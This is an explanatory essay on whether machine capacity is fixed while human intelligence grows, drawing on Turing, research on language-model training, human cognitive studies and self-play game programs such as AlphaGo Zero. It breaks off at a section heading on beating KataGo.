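# Is machine intelligence fixed while human intelligence grows?

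## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do things that people need intelligence to do, such as playing chess, translating a letter or answering a question. Many people believe that a machine's intelligence is fixed when engineers build it, that a person's intelligence grows with learning and experience, and that machines therefore cannot replace people. Parts of this view are older than electronic computers. The view combines several claims, each of which could be true even if the others were false, and "fixed" can mean different things.

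### How its holders put it

The plainest recent statement of the claim is in Samarakoon's (2026) *Beyond Computation*, an essay for Georgetown University. Samarakoon writes that people ask questions and look for understanding beyond what already exists, whereas AI "can only work with what it has already learned" and lacks "the ability to adapt in a lasting way". Samarakoon also notes that many organisations already use AI for work that people used to do, especially data analysis and repetitive tasks, and does not claim that people's jobs are safe.

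In Mind Matters' *Machines cannot take over*, the computer science professor Robert J. Marks says that a bigger computer can still only calculate, just as a bigger truck can still only haul things. The neurosurgeon Michael Egnor goes further in Mind Matters' *Can machines really learn?*. He thinks that machines can change over time but that only people learn. He imagines a mathematics reference book on a classroom table. Its binding cracks where students open it most, so after some months it falls open at the chapters they need. Nobody would say that the book has learned anything, and Egnor thinks that computers that improve with use haven't learned anything either.

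The conclusion about replacement often has a religious or moral source. Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, describes a splendour of humanity that "no machine can ever replace" (quoted in the Catholic News Herald). Leo also denies that AI systems undergo experiences or "mature through relationships". That passage, which National Catholic Register reproduces in *No, AI Isn’t Conscious. But Saying So Invites Further Discernment* (2026), divided readers. Kravcenko, in *§99 of Magnifica Humanitas and the Failure of Moral Imagination*, welcomes much of the encyclical but thinks this passage will not age well.

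Leo is writing about the worth of persons. Replaceability in the labour market is the narrower question of whether a machine can do a person's job well and cheaply enough for an employer to use it instead. A typist can lose a job to a word processor without losing any of the worth Leo has in mind.

### The argument and its missing premise

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A machine's capacity is fixed.
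2. A person's intelligence grows.
3. Therefore machines cannot replace people.

Step 3 does not follow from the other two. Even if a machine's level never changes and a person's rises every year, the machine can still do a job that requires less than its level. The argument also needs the premise, which its proponents seldom state, that the work requires more than the machine's fixed level.

In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, a talk to the London Mathematical Society, the British mathematician Alan Turing described the Automatic Computing Engine, a machine he was then designing. He expected it to do the work of about 10,000 "computers", meaning people who calculated with pencil and paper, and he expected large-scale hand computing to die out. The machine did not need these people's ability to learn in order to take over their calculations. Whether the same is true of most jobs is an empirical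 question about work that no theory of machines can settle.

The word "level" carries a second assumption, that people and machines can be ranked on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out how much depends on that scale. Forecasts of exponential growth in intelligence and forecasts of no growth both require it, because without it there is no quantity to plot. A program can beat every living chess player and be unable to boil an egg, so it is safer to ask about particular tasks than about a level.

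### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

The idea that a machine cannot exceed its instructions goes back to the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed and lectured on in Turin in 1840. Luigi Menabrea, a military engineer, published an account of it in French in 1842, and Ada Lovelace translated it in 1843, adding extensive notes. In one note she warned against exaggerating the engine's powers, writing that it had no pretensions to "originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She was writing about originality rather than growth, but a machine that only carries out its orders cannot add to them, so her remark also became the standard objection to machine learning.

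Turing gave an early reply to the claim in a 1947 lecture, which the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing* lists as the first public lecture to mention computer intelligence. He granted that people had so far used computing machines only for jobs thought out in detail beforehand, but asked his audience to imagine a machine whose instruction tables (its program) could occasionally modify themselves. After a while the instructions might have changed beyond recognition, yet the machine might still be getting the results its makers wanted, and more efficiently than they had planned. He compared it to a pupil who learns from a master and then adds "much more by his own work". He said that letting a machine rewrite its instructions gave it a mechanism for learning from experience, but that the mechanism alone "does not get us very far".

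Turing also asked for "fair play" for machines. A human mathematician has had years of training, which Turing likened to putting instruction tables into a machine, and even then adds little to the body of knowledge. Since no person develops unaided, he argued, we should not expect a machine to do so.

Turing (1950) returned to the subject in a paper for the philosophy journal *Mind*. He listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including "learn from experience". Turing suspected that people made such claims because they had seen thousands of machines, each useless for anything but its one purpose, and concluded that all machines must be like that. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had had no evidence of machines that could learn, which is different from having evidence that there could be none. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer,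 so with enough storage and speed, and the right program, it could have mimicked any other digital machine, including one that learns.

That point also applies to Marks's truck. Marks is right that Turing's theoretical machine of the 1930s could, in principle, calculate anything today's computers can. But learning, as engineers now implement it, is itself a calculation, so a limit on what any computer can calculate doesn't determine how much a particular computer will learn.

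Turing proposed writing a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing an adult mind line by line, which he estimated would take about sixty programmers fifty years. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. Part of the teaching would use punishment signals, which would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and reward signals, which would make it more likely to. Reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and reward, uses the same principle today. Turing had tried the method on one such machine and taught it a few things, but he thought his teaching was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

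Turing did not expect the first child machine to be a good one. The experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. This process would resemble evolution but be faster, because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could try to fix it. The plan therefore allows for both changing a machine through teaching and replacing it with a better one.

Turing thought some readers would find the idea of a learning machine paradoxical. If a machine's rules describe how it will react whatever happens to it, how can the rules change? He answered that the basic rules stay the same and that learning changes lesser rules, which hold only for a time. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States but didn't explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* summarises an unpublished 1948 report in which he had already sketched nets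 of simple components that a trainer could shape towards a desired function. Modern neural networks, unlike his nets, are built in layers, but they have the same division between a fixed procedure and contents that training changes.

### What changes inside a language model

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine what it does with an input. A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes the probability of each possible next word. (In practice it works with fragments of words.) If w stands for all the weights and x for the text supplied, the model is a function f(w, x) whose output is a list of probabilities.

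A shop might use such a model to answer customers' questions, such as "When do you close on Fridays?" The software turns the question into numbers, combines them with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and calculates a probability for every possible next word. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it has a full sentence, such as "We close at six." Using the weights to produce an answer in this way is called inference, and it normally leaves them unchanged.

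The model predicts "six" because many shops in its training text closed at six. During training, which took place earlier, developers ran the model over a large amount of text, compared its predictions with the words that actually came next, and each time adjusted the weights slightly to make the right word more probable.

This shop closes at eight. The owner can put a notice saying so in front of every customer's question, and the model will then probably answer "eight". The notice is part of the context, x, which is text the model can use while answering but which doesn't change w. If the next conversation starts without the notice, the answer goes back to six. The owner can instead pay for fine-tuning, which is further training of the finished model on a smaller set of examples, here a few hundred questions and answers about the shop. Fine-tuning changes w, so the model now answers "eight"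 without the notice. It can also make the model give wrong answers to questions it used to get right. The most severe form of this is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network abruptly loses earlier skills or knowledge when it trains on something new.

The shop's model also illustrates the difference between capacity, knowledge and skill, which people often confuse. Capacity is the limit on what a system could learn. For a network, it is the range of behaviour that f could produce under any setting of the weights, and it depends on the network's structure and size. Knowledge is the information held in the current weights, such as usual closing times. Skill is the ability to do a kind of task well, such as answering a customer's unusual question clearly and correctly. Just as filling Turing's notebook adds no pages, fine-tuning gives the shop's model new knowledge and perhaps new skill without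 changing its capacity.

So even if premise 1 is true, little follows from it. A fixed capacity limits what a machine can learn only when that capacity is nearly full or when nothing new can be stored in it. A machine's capacity also can't be compared directly with a person's knowledge, because they are different quantities.

Capacity can be the real obstacle. Turing guessed that a machine would need no more than about 10⁹ binary digits of storage to pass for a person in typed conversation, and he considered 10⁷ practicable with the techniques of 1950. By his figures, the machines of his day could have been too small by a factor of a hundred, which engineers could fix by building larger ones.

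### Four things that might be fixed

Even setting capacity aside, "the machine" in premise 1 could mean any of four things. One is the model within a single conversation. The context grows with every message, so the shop's model can use details the customer mentioned earlier. Its behaviour can therefore change during the conversation, but it loses what it has picked up when the conversation ends.

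If the deployed model's weights no longer change once it is in use, it is a frozen model, and premise 1 is literally true of it. Even if ten thousand customers correct it about Friday's closing time, its weights w will not change.

A model usually runs inside a program, called a scaffold, that supplies it with tools, memory files and instructions. Suppose the shop's scaffold saves each correction to a file and adds that file to the context of every later conversation. The answers will then improve from week to week while the weights stay frozen. Whether the machine counts as fixed depends on whether "the machine" includes the file.

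Lastly, a developer releases a succession of models. Each new release has different weights and may have a larger or differently built network, so capacity itself can change between releases. If AI systems do part of the work on their successors, and each improved system is better at making the next improvement, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Customers don't see these changes, because the same chat window may run a different model from one year to the next.

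Samarakoon's remark that AI can only work with what it has already learned fits frozen weights well, but it fits the notice and the correction file badly because both bring in facts that weren't in the training data. Samarakoon also worries that as AI produces more of the world's text, new models may train largely on the output of older ones and errors may accumulate. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, share this worry and add that high-quality human text is finite. These concerns are a reason to think that progress across the succession of models could slow or go wrong, but they are not evidence that it has stopped.

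Rodriguez Louro and Rodger also object to measuring AI against individual people, since human intelligence is social and builds up over generations. That seems right, but the same standard should apply to AI. If human growth includes what each generation passes on to the next, it should be compared with the growth of successive models and all the people who build them, while a single frozen model should be compared with one person on one day.

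### Four questions for any case

Four questions bring the claim down to something one can check in a given system, whether a person or a program:

1. What changes? It might be the weights, the context, a file of notes, the code of the scaffold, or the whole model.
2. Does the change last once the conversation or the task is over?
3. Does it help on new tasks without harming performance on old ones? Learning one thing after another while keeping what came before goes by the name of continual learning.
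4. Who starts the change, and who checks that it is an improvement?

Rodriguez Louro and Rodger mean the last of these when they call AI dependent on human "input, evaluation and correction". Turing's plea for fair play applies here too, since people also learn from teachers and examiners, and few choose what they are taught.

Egnor's book is a good first case for these questions. Its binding changes, and the change lasts until the teacher replaces the copy. The students cause the change unintentionally or the teacher causes it deliberately, and only the teacher is in a position to check the result. The book fails on the third question because it gains nothing on new tasks. A cracked spine helps readers reach an existing chapter faster, but it cannot supply a chapter on a topic the author left out, and it may even make the neglected chapters harder to find. We can see this failure without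 deciding what a mind is. Egnor holds that computers work on the same principle as the book, which can be tested for programs. His further claim, that "only things with minds can learn", is partly a decision about how to use the word "learn", so an employer could accept it in full and still choose a program over a person.

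## What grows in a person and what stays level

Premise 2 is that a person's intelligence grows. People do learn a great deal over a lifetime, but their standing relative to one another changes much less. A fifteen-year-old can solve problems that a five-year-old can't, and most people get better at their jobs with practice. Psychologists have also found that a child who outscores most classmates at 11 will probably still outscore most of them at 77. It takes some care to tell whether a study has measured learning or relative standing.

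### Two kinds of ability

*Students' intelligence test results after six and sixteen months of irregular schooling* quotes Linda Gottfredson's definition of intelligence, which includes the ability to "learn quickly and learn from experience" and covers more than book learning. By that definition, learning Portuguese uses a person's intelligence without necessarily increasing it.

Psychologists separate two kinds of ability, a distinction that Raymond Cattell introduced in the 1940s. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, such as working out which shape completes a pattern. Crystallised intelligence is the knowledge and skill a person has acquired, such as vocabulary.

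Fluid intelligence rises quickly through childhood and adolescence, peaks in early adulthood and then declines, slowly at first and faster in old age. Crystallised intelligence usually keeps rising into middle age or later and holds up longer. A sixty-year-old lawyer may be slower than a trainee at a new kind of puzzle and still be much better at law. The exact ages depend on the test and the method. Studies that compare people of different ages on a single day can exaggerate the decline, because the older people also had less schooling.

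An IQ score doesn't show most of a child's growth, because test designers set the average for each age group at 100. A child who scores 100 at eight and again at fifteen has become far better at reasoning but is still average for their age.

### The same test at 11 and in old age

To see growth in the ability itself, researchers need to give the same people the same test many years apart. Scotland gave the Moray House Test, a general intelligence test, to almost every eleven-year-old in the country on 1 June 1932, and did the same with a new group of eleven-year-olds on 4 June 1947. *Cohort Profile Update* (Taylor, Pattie and Deary, 2018) reports that 87,498 children born in 1921 and 70,805 born in 1936 took part. Ian Deary and his colleagues in Edinburgh later traced 550 people from the first group, then about 79, and 1,091 from the second, then about 70, and gave them the same test again.

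Their scores had risen a long way. *Effect sizes of APOE e4 on the same general cognitive ability test* gives the 1936 group's average as 49.3 points at 11 and 64.6 at 70. Nobody tested them in between, so the figures can't show when scores peaked, though most of the rise presumably came before adulthood. Among people who came back for every later session, scores fell by 0.44 of a standard deviation between 70 and 79 in the 1936 group, and by 0.98 between 79 and 90 in the 1921 group. The decline in the whole population was probably steeper, since people who are ill or confused tend to drop out of such studies.

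Part of the decline is biological. The paper's main subject is APOE e4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. In the 1936 group, carriers and non-carriers had the same average score at age 11. Carriers were 0.4 points behind at 70 and 2.9 points behind at 76.

People's rank order changed less than their scores. In another sample of Scots born in 1936, *Predicting and retrodicting intelligence between childhood and old age* reports a correlation of 0.72 between IQ at 11 and a reading test at 77. (A correlation of 1 would mean the childhood score predicted the later one perfectly, and 0 that it didn't help.) The reading test depends on word knowledge, which is a crystallised ability, and the correlations with fluid tests were lower. A correlation doesn't measure growth that everyone shares, so it would still be 0.72 if everyone had scored 15 points higher at 77.

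### What a year of school adds

People with more schooling score higher on intelligence tests, but this could be because children who score well stay at school longer. Researchers can't test this by making randomly chosen children leave early. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) therefore pools the results of earlier studies that used one of three substitutes for such an experiment. This meta-analysis covers 42 datasets and 615,812 people.

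In some of the studies, researchers tested people when they were young and again as adults, to see whether those with more education did better the second time than their early scores predicted. The estimated gain in these studies was 1.2 IQ points per extra year of education.

Other studies used changes in the law. From 1955 to 1972 Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, district by district, so researchers could compare young men who differed mainly in when their district made the change. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes the Norwegian study, which used the military test scores of more than 100,000 men at age 19 and estimated a gain of 3.7 points per year of school. The average across all the law-change studies was 2.1 points.

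The remaining studies used birthday cutoffs for starting school. Because of these cutoffs, two children born a few weeks apart can differ by a whole year of schooling. This method gave the largest gain, 5.2 points, but nearly half of its tests covered material that schools teach directly. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob also found no study using this method that had checked whether the gain lasted into adulthood.

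In the law-change studies, the benefit of schooling was no smaller at 71 than at 18, but in the studies that adjusted for early scores, it shrank from 2.2 points at 18 to 0.5 at 83. Schooling also raised scores on fluid tests, which suggests that schools teach more than facts. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that school may exercise reasoning and memory, but may also teach strategies and test-taking skills that raise fluid scores without much change in the underlying ability.

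Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not settle which of these it was, because most of the studies they analyzed reported scores on particular tests, not the general factor, or *g*. This factor is a statistical estimate of what performance on many different tests has in common. They also could not tell whether the gains add up from year to year, so two points per year of school may not amount to 24 points over twelve years.

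A later correction reduces the estimated benefit of university. Suppose two ten-year-olds both score 110, and only one later goes to university. Test scores are partly luck, and university students are abler than average as a group, so the future student is more likely to be an abler child who had a bad day, and the other a less able child who had a good one. The future student will probably score higher as an adult even if university adds nothing, and the usual method counts that difference as an effect of university. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, corrected for this error in data on British people born in 1970. They also allowed for a crude adult test that did not distinguish well among able people. They estimated a gain of 0.4 IQ points per year of higher education, where earlier studies had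 typically found about one.

Their correction covers a single dataset, but none of the higher-education studies in the meta-analysis had corrected for the error. The law-change studies avoid it because they don't depend on a childhood score. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* instead treats genetic variants associated with longer schooling as a kind of natural experiment. It found that intelligence lengthens schooling and that a year of schooling adds about 0.16 of a standard deviation, or 2.4 IQ points. That method relies on the debatable assumption that the variants don't raise test scores in some other way. The law-change figure of about two points seems the most trustworthy, though it applies mainly to pupils who would otherwise have left school as early as they could.

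### Training that doesn't spread

If schooling raises general ability only slightly, a more direct method might do better. Working memory holds and manipulates information for a few seconds, as when someone adds up prices in their head. People with good working memories tend to do well on fluid tests, so many researchers hoped that exercising working memory would raise fluid intelligence.

The test of this idea is whether training transfers to other tasks. *What Is Targeted When We Train Working Memory?* defines near transfer as improvement on tasks similar to the trained one, and far transfer as improvement on tasks that differ from it in structure or appearance. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme pooled 87 studies in 2016. According to *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, they found that training improved performance by about 0.8 standard deviations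 on the trained tasks or very similar ones, about 0.3 on other working-memory tasks, and less than 0.1 on tests of verbal and nonverbal ability, reading comprehension and arithmetic.

A review by Au and colleagues, cited in *Are training and transfer effects of working memory updating training*, did find far transfer. But *Reliable gains?* argues that the studies reporting transfer to fluid intelligence had far too few participants, which makes flukes more likely.

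Without a comparison group, the effect of practice on test scores can easily be mistaken for growth in intelligence. In a randomised trial reported in *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, adults aged 18 to 40 trained their working memory online for six weeks, while a second group trained their processing speed and a third did no training. The trainees improved on the tasks they had practised. Scores on several intelligence tests also rose, but by similar amounts in all three groups, apparently because everyone was taking the tests for the second time.

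The evidence from these programmes counts against the idea that the mind works like a muscle, so that exercising it on one task strengthens it for all the others. It doesn't show that nothing can raise fluid intelligence, because the programmes are short, often ten or twelve hours in total, whereas a school year takes many hundreds.

### What experts acquire

People can still improve enormously at what they practise. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) describes a college student who could at first repeat back about seven random digits, which is normal, and 79 after more than 200 hours of training. When he switched to letters of the alphabet, he could manage only about six, according to the original 1980 report by Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon. He had learned ways to group and label digits, but his short-term memory had not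 otherwise grown.

Chase had already found something similar in chess, working with Herbert Simon in 1973. They showed players a position from a game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master remembered far more than weaker players and worked in larger groups of pieces. When the pieces were rearranged at random, the master's large advantage disappeared. According to *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, Chase and Simon concluded that experts and novices can hold the same number of items in short-term memory, perhaps about seven. A novice's items are single pieces, while a master's are familiar groups of pieces, or "chunks".

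Sala and Gobet (2016) later revised one part of this result. In *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, they pooled studies from several fields and found that experts keep some advantage even on random material. This supports the chunking explanation, since a shuffled board will still contain a few familiar groups of pieces by chance.

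Skill is narrow even within chess. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* cites a study in which Merim Bilalić and colleagues looked at players who specialised in certain openings, the first moves of a game. In positions from openings they didn't play, their skill was a full standard deviation lower. A grandmaster would play at the level of a master, which is still far better than almost everyone else.

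A separate and more bitter dispute concerns how much of the difference between experts and everyone else comes from practice. In 1993 Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer asked student violinists to estimate how long they had practised alone. By age 20 the best averaged more than 10,000 hours, the good ones about 7,800 and the least accomplished about 4,600. The researchers concluded that "deliberate practice", meaning structured work designed to improve performance, largely accounts for differences in how well people perform.

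*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara et al., 2014) tested that conclusion on 88 studies with 11,135 participants. After a correction reported by Hambrick and colleagues, deliberate practice explained 14 per cent of the variation in performance between people. The figure was 24 per cent for games, 23 for music, 20 for sports, 5 for education and 1 for professions. The figure for professions is weak evidence because it comes from only 321 people.

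Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, replied that most of these studies had measured something looser than deliberate practice. After excluding studies that failed their criteria, they got 29 per cent, or 61 per cent after correcting for measurement error. Hambrick and colleagues object that Ericsson, in an earlier reply, had rejected studies he used to cite as evidence for deliberate practice, including some of his own. Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the violin study with stricter controls and did not reproduce its main result.

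Both sides accept that individuals improve greatly through practice, which is enough to support premise 2. They disagree about differences between people. The same amount of practice doesn't improve everyone equally. In one group of Argentine chess players, masters estimated that they had needed anywhere from 3,016 to 23,608 hours of practice to reach that level.

Human learning depends heavily on supervision when it is most effective. In Ericsson and Harwell's description of deliberate practice, a qualified teacher picks the goal and the exercises, and the student gets immediate feedback, tries again and returns for another assessment.

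### How the brain adds memories without erasing old ones

A violinist who learns a new concerto doesn't lose the old ones, so the brain must avoid the catastrophic forgetting that can affect artificial neural networks. In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed an explanation called complementary learning systems. In their theory, the brain uses both a fast store and a slow one because neither would be enough alone.

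The slow store is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It keeps related knowledge in overlapping patterns of connections, which is how a child who has met a few dogs knows roughly what to expect of the next one. But a sudden large change to those connections, made to record one new fact, would damage the other memories that use them. *EPS mid-career prize* gives the example of a simulated network that recognises spoken words. If researchers train it quickly on just one new word, it will overwrite some of the old ones. It can learn the new word without overwriting them only in small steps, with the old words mixed in.

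The fast store is the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. It gives each experience its own sparse pattern, which uses few of the connections that other memories need, so it can record an event after a single exposure. In an example adapted from *Neural Population Dynamics and Cognitive Function*, someone can learn that their own dog is afraid of balloons without concluding that all dogs are.

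The hippocampus then replays its recent memories to the cortex, which gradually integrates them with older ones. *Computational Constraints in Cognitive Theories of Forgetting* explains that this transfer, called consolidation, has to be slow for the same reason the simulated network had to learn slowly. Part of the evidence for replay comes from recordings in animals. *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* describes how, when an animal moves around, cells in its hippocampus fire in a sequence, which they repeat at a faster speed while it rests.

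Researchers have since refined the theory. According to *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways*, the cortex can quickly learn new information that fits what a person already knows, and some memories may depend on the hippocampus throughout a person's life.

The best-known case of memory failure is Henry Molaison, whom scientists called H.M. until his death in 2008. In 1953, when he was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed much of the hippocampus and some nearby tissue from both sides of his brain to treat severe epilepsy. Molaison could still hold a conversation and remember his childhood, but he had lost some memories from the years before the operation and could form almost no lasting memories of new events. If the cortex takes years to absorb memories, the theory predicts that he would lose recent ones and keep old ones, as he did.

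Molaison's intelligence seemed intact. Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported in 1957 that his IQ was 112, compared with 104 before the operation. A person can therefore reason normally and still be unable to add to what they know. In that respect Molaison resembled a frozen model, which can use its context but keeps nothing from it. The resemblance is only partial, because he could still learn some skills. Milner later taught him to trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror, and he improved over several days, although each time he believed he had never done it before. Some skills evidently reach long-term memory without going through the hippocampus. Because the operation also damaged neighbouring areas, his case can't show what the hippocampus does by itself.

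### Growth from one generation to the next

Average scores can also rise without any individual becoming more able, if each generation does better than the last did at the same age. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* puts the rise during the twentieth century at about three IQ points a decade. Researchers call this rise the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it systematically in the 1980s. Over thirty years it adds up to about nine points, more than most estimates of how much one person gains from several years of university.

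In several countries the rise has stopped or reversed. The same paper cites a review that found falling scores in seven European countries. *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2019) dates the decline in Norway, where young men take an intelligence test for military service, to men born after 1975. Some researchers have suggested that such declines are genetic, because people with lower scores have more children. If that were the cause, the decline would appear between families but not between brothers with the same parents. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018) compared brothers born between 1962 and 1991 and found the rise, the turning point and the fall within families. The cause must be something that changed in their environment, though the comparison doesn't identify it.

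It is also unclear how much ability people gained or lost. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reports that the Norwegian decline was sharp in arithmetic and vocabulary. This may be because people now calculate with digital tools and the test's vocabulary is out of date, in which case some of the fall reflects the test rather than the men's ability. The rise is open to the same doubt. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* points out that higher scores don't mean a younger generation is "smarter" in practice. Still, schools and culture do seem able to raise or lower what a whole population can do.

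### What this means for premise 2

Human intelligence clearly grows if "intelligence" means knowledge and skill. Adults can keep adding to both for decades, and this is probably the growth most people have in mind when they say experience makes someone better at a job. If "intelligence" means general ability, it grows in childhood, but the gains from schooling are modest and disputed, and it tends to decline in old age.

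This weakens the contrast between people and machines. Nobody has measured the upper limit of what a person could learn, but adults seem to do most of their learning within limits that change little, such as a short-term memory that holds only a few chunks of information. Premise 1 is that a machine's capacity is fixed, and something similar may be true of an adult. To compare the two fairly, we would need to ask whether a machine can also keep adding knowledge and skill within a fixed capacity.

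## Game programs that learned from their own play

Since the 1950s, programs that play board games have become more skilled through experience while their capacity stayed fixed. They are the clearest counterexample to the idea that a machine cannot improve this way. But they stop learning once their training ends, and they can then lose in the same way again and again.

### Samuel's checkers program

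Arthur Samuel of IBM spent his spare time in the 1950s teaching a computer to play checkers, or draughts. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, explains how the program chose its moves. It looked a few moves ahead and gave each position it reached a score, which was a weighted sum:

score = c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ + c₃t₃ + …

Each term t measured one feature of the position, such as how freely each side could move, and each coefficient c set how much that feature counted. The program picked the move that would lead to the best score if its opponent always chose the reply that was worst for the program.

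Samuel's program learned by changing the coefficients that weighted each feature of the board. Looking several moves ahead usually gives a more accurate score than evaluating the board as it stands, so Samuel used the look-ahead score to correct the immediate one. At each turn the program compared the score it had given the board on its previous move with its current look-ahead score. If the position had turned out better than the earlier score suggested, the program raised the coefficients of the features in its favour. It used 16 features at a time and replaced uninformative ones with others from a reserve list.

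The program practiced by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its scoring after every move, while Beta kept the same scoring for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's scoring. When Alpha had lost three times, the program usually set Alpha's largest coefficient to zero, a crude way to change scoring that had stopped improving.

In the first test, Samuel began with an arbitrary set of equally weighted features. The program played extremely poorly for seven games. By the end of 28 games, people described it as "a better-than-average player", though Samuel thought its learning was erratic. He concluded that a computer could learn to beat its programmer after 8 or 10 hours of playing time. This is hard to reconcile with Lovelace's objection, since Samuel did not know how to play that well himself.

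He supplied a good deal by hand. He wrote the list of 38 features himself because he had found no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own. He also fixed in advance that having more pieces than the opponent was good. He noted that the program would have learned to give its pieces away if he had set this the other way round.

Samuel also tried simple memorising, in a version of the program that stored about 53,000 positions with their scores. It learned to open well but barely improved in the middle of the game. The version that adjusted its coefficients played a good middle game, but its openings were weak, and after 28 games it still could not win a standard ending with two kings against one.

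The reputation of Samuel's checkers program soon exceeded its playing strength. In 1962 it won a publicised game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM called one of the nation's foremost players. Jonathan Schaeffer disputes that description in an account reprinted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. According to later analysis by Schaeffer's own program, Chinook, the game was a draw until Nealey moved the last piece guarding his back row. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws, and in 1966 Samuel's program lost all eight of its games against the two contenders for the world championship. Samuel conceded in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that the program was "still unable to outplay checker masters".

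### How AlphaGo Zero trained itself

The method's most striking success came in Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. That version had begun by imitating human experts, but its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without using any human games.

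Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single neural network, (p, v) = f(w, s). It takes a position s and returns a list p, with a probability for each possible move, and a number v, which estimates who will win. The weights w start out random, so at first both outputs are worthless. Training then repeats five steps:

1. The network proposes moves by calculating p for the current position.
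2. A search improves on the proposal. The program explores 1,600 continuations, starting with the moves that p favours and returning most often to those that lead to positions with a high v. The share of visits that each move receives gives a new list of probabilities, π, which is usually much better than p.
3. The program picks a move using π, then does the same for the other side, and so on to the end of the game. The rules determine the winner, and the program records the result, z, as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
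4. Training adjusts w so that, on positions from recent games, p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.
5. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55 per cent of them, it takes over and generates the next batch of games.

The fourth step minimises this quantity:

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖w‖²

The first part is large when the network predicted the wrong winner. The second is large when the network gave little probability to moves that the search rated highly. The third keeps the weights small, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

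Suppose the network gives a capture a probability of 60 per cent and a defensive move 5 per cent. The search follows the capture a few moves further, finds that it loses a group of stones, and gives most of its visits to the defensive move. After training, the network will give that kind of defensive move a higher probability before any search. The next search can then use its 1,600 continuations to explore what follows, so it produces better moves for the network to learn from.

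In the first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. A second run with a larger network lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, a version that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

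Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It was better at predicting human experts' moves, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred variations that professionals had not known. It was surprisingly late to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

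The training showed no sign of catastrophic forgetting, possibly because each batch mixed positions from the latest 500,000 games. However, all of those positions came from Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, as well as to Go. The same method worked for all three games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each, so skill at one game did not transfer to the others.

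### Where the method works

Samuel had chosen checkers partly because it has a definite goal and known rules, and he warned that many problems of economic importance lack such rules. AlphaGo Zero depended on the same conditions. Exact rules let it work out the consequences of any move without error. It could score games without a human judge, though DeepMind had to use a stricter scoring system than people do, because the usual ones can be unclear when a game stops early. It could also practise far more than a person, who would need more than 1,300 years to play its 4.9 million games at ten a day. By contrast, a manager who reorganises a department gets one attempt, and may not know for a year whether it worked.

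Mathematics and programming meet some of these conditions, because software can compare an answer with the correct one or run code on test cases. Developers now use these checks to train language models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, software checks each one, and training makes the correct ones more probable. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that it had trained a model, R1-Zero, this way without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. During training, its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, R1-Zero started from a model that had already learned from vast amounts of human text, and it needed a supply of problems with known answers. The method is also much harder to apply to tasks such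 as writing a letter of condolence, where software cannot mark a response right or wrong.

### A way to beat KataGo

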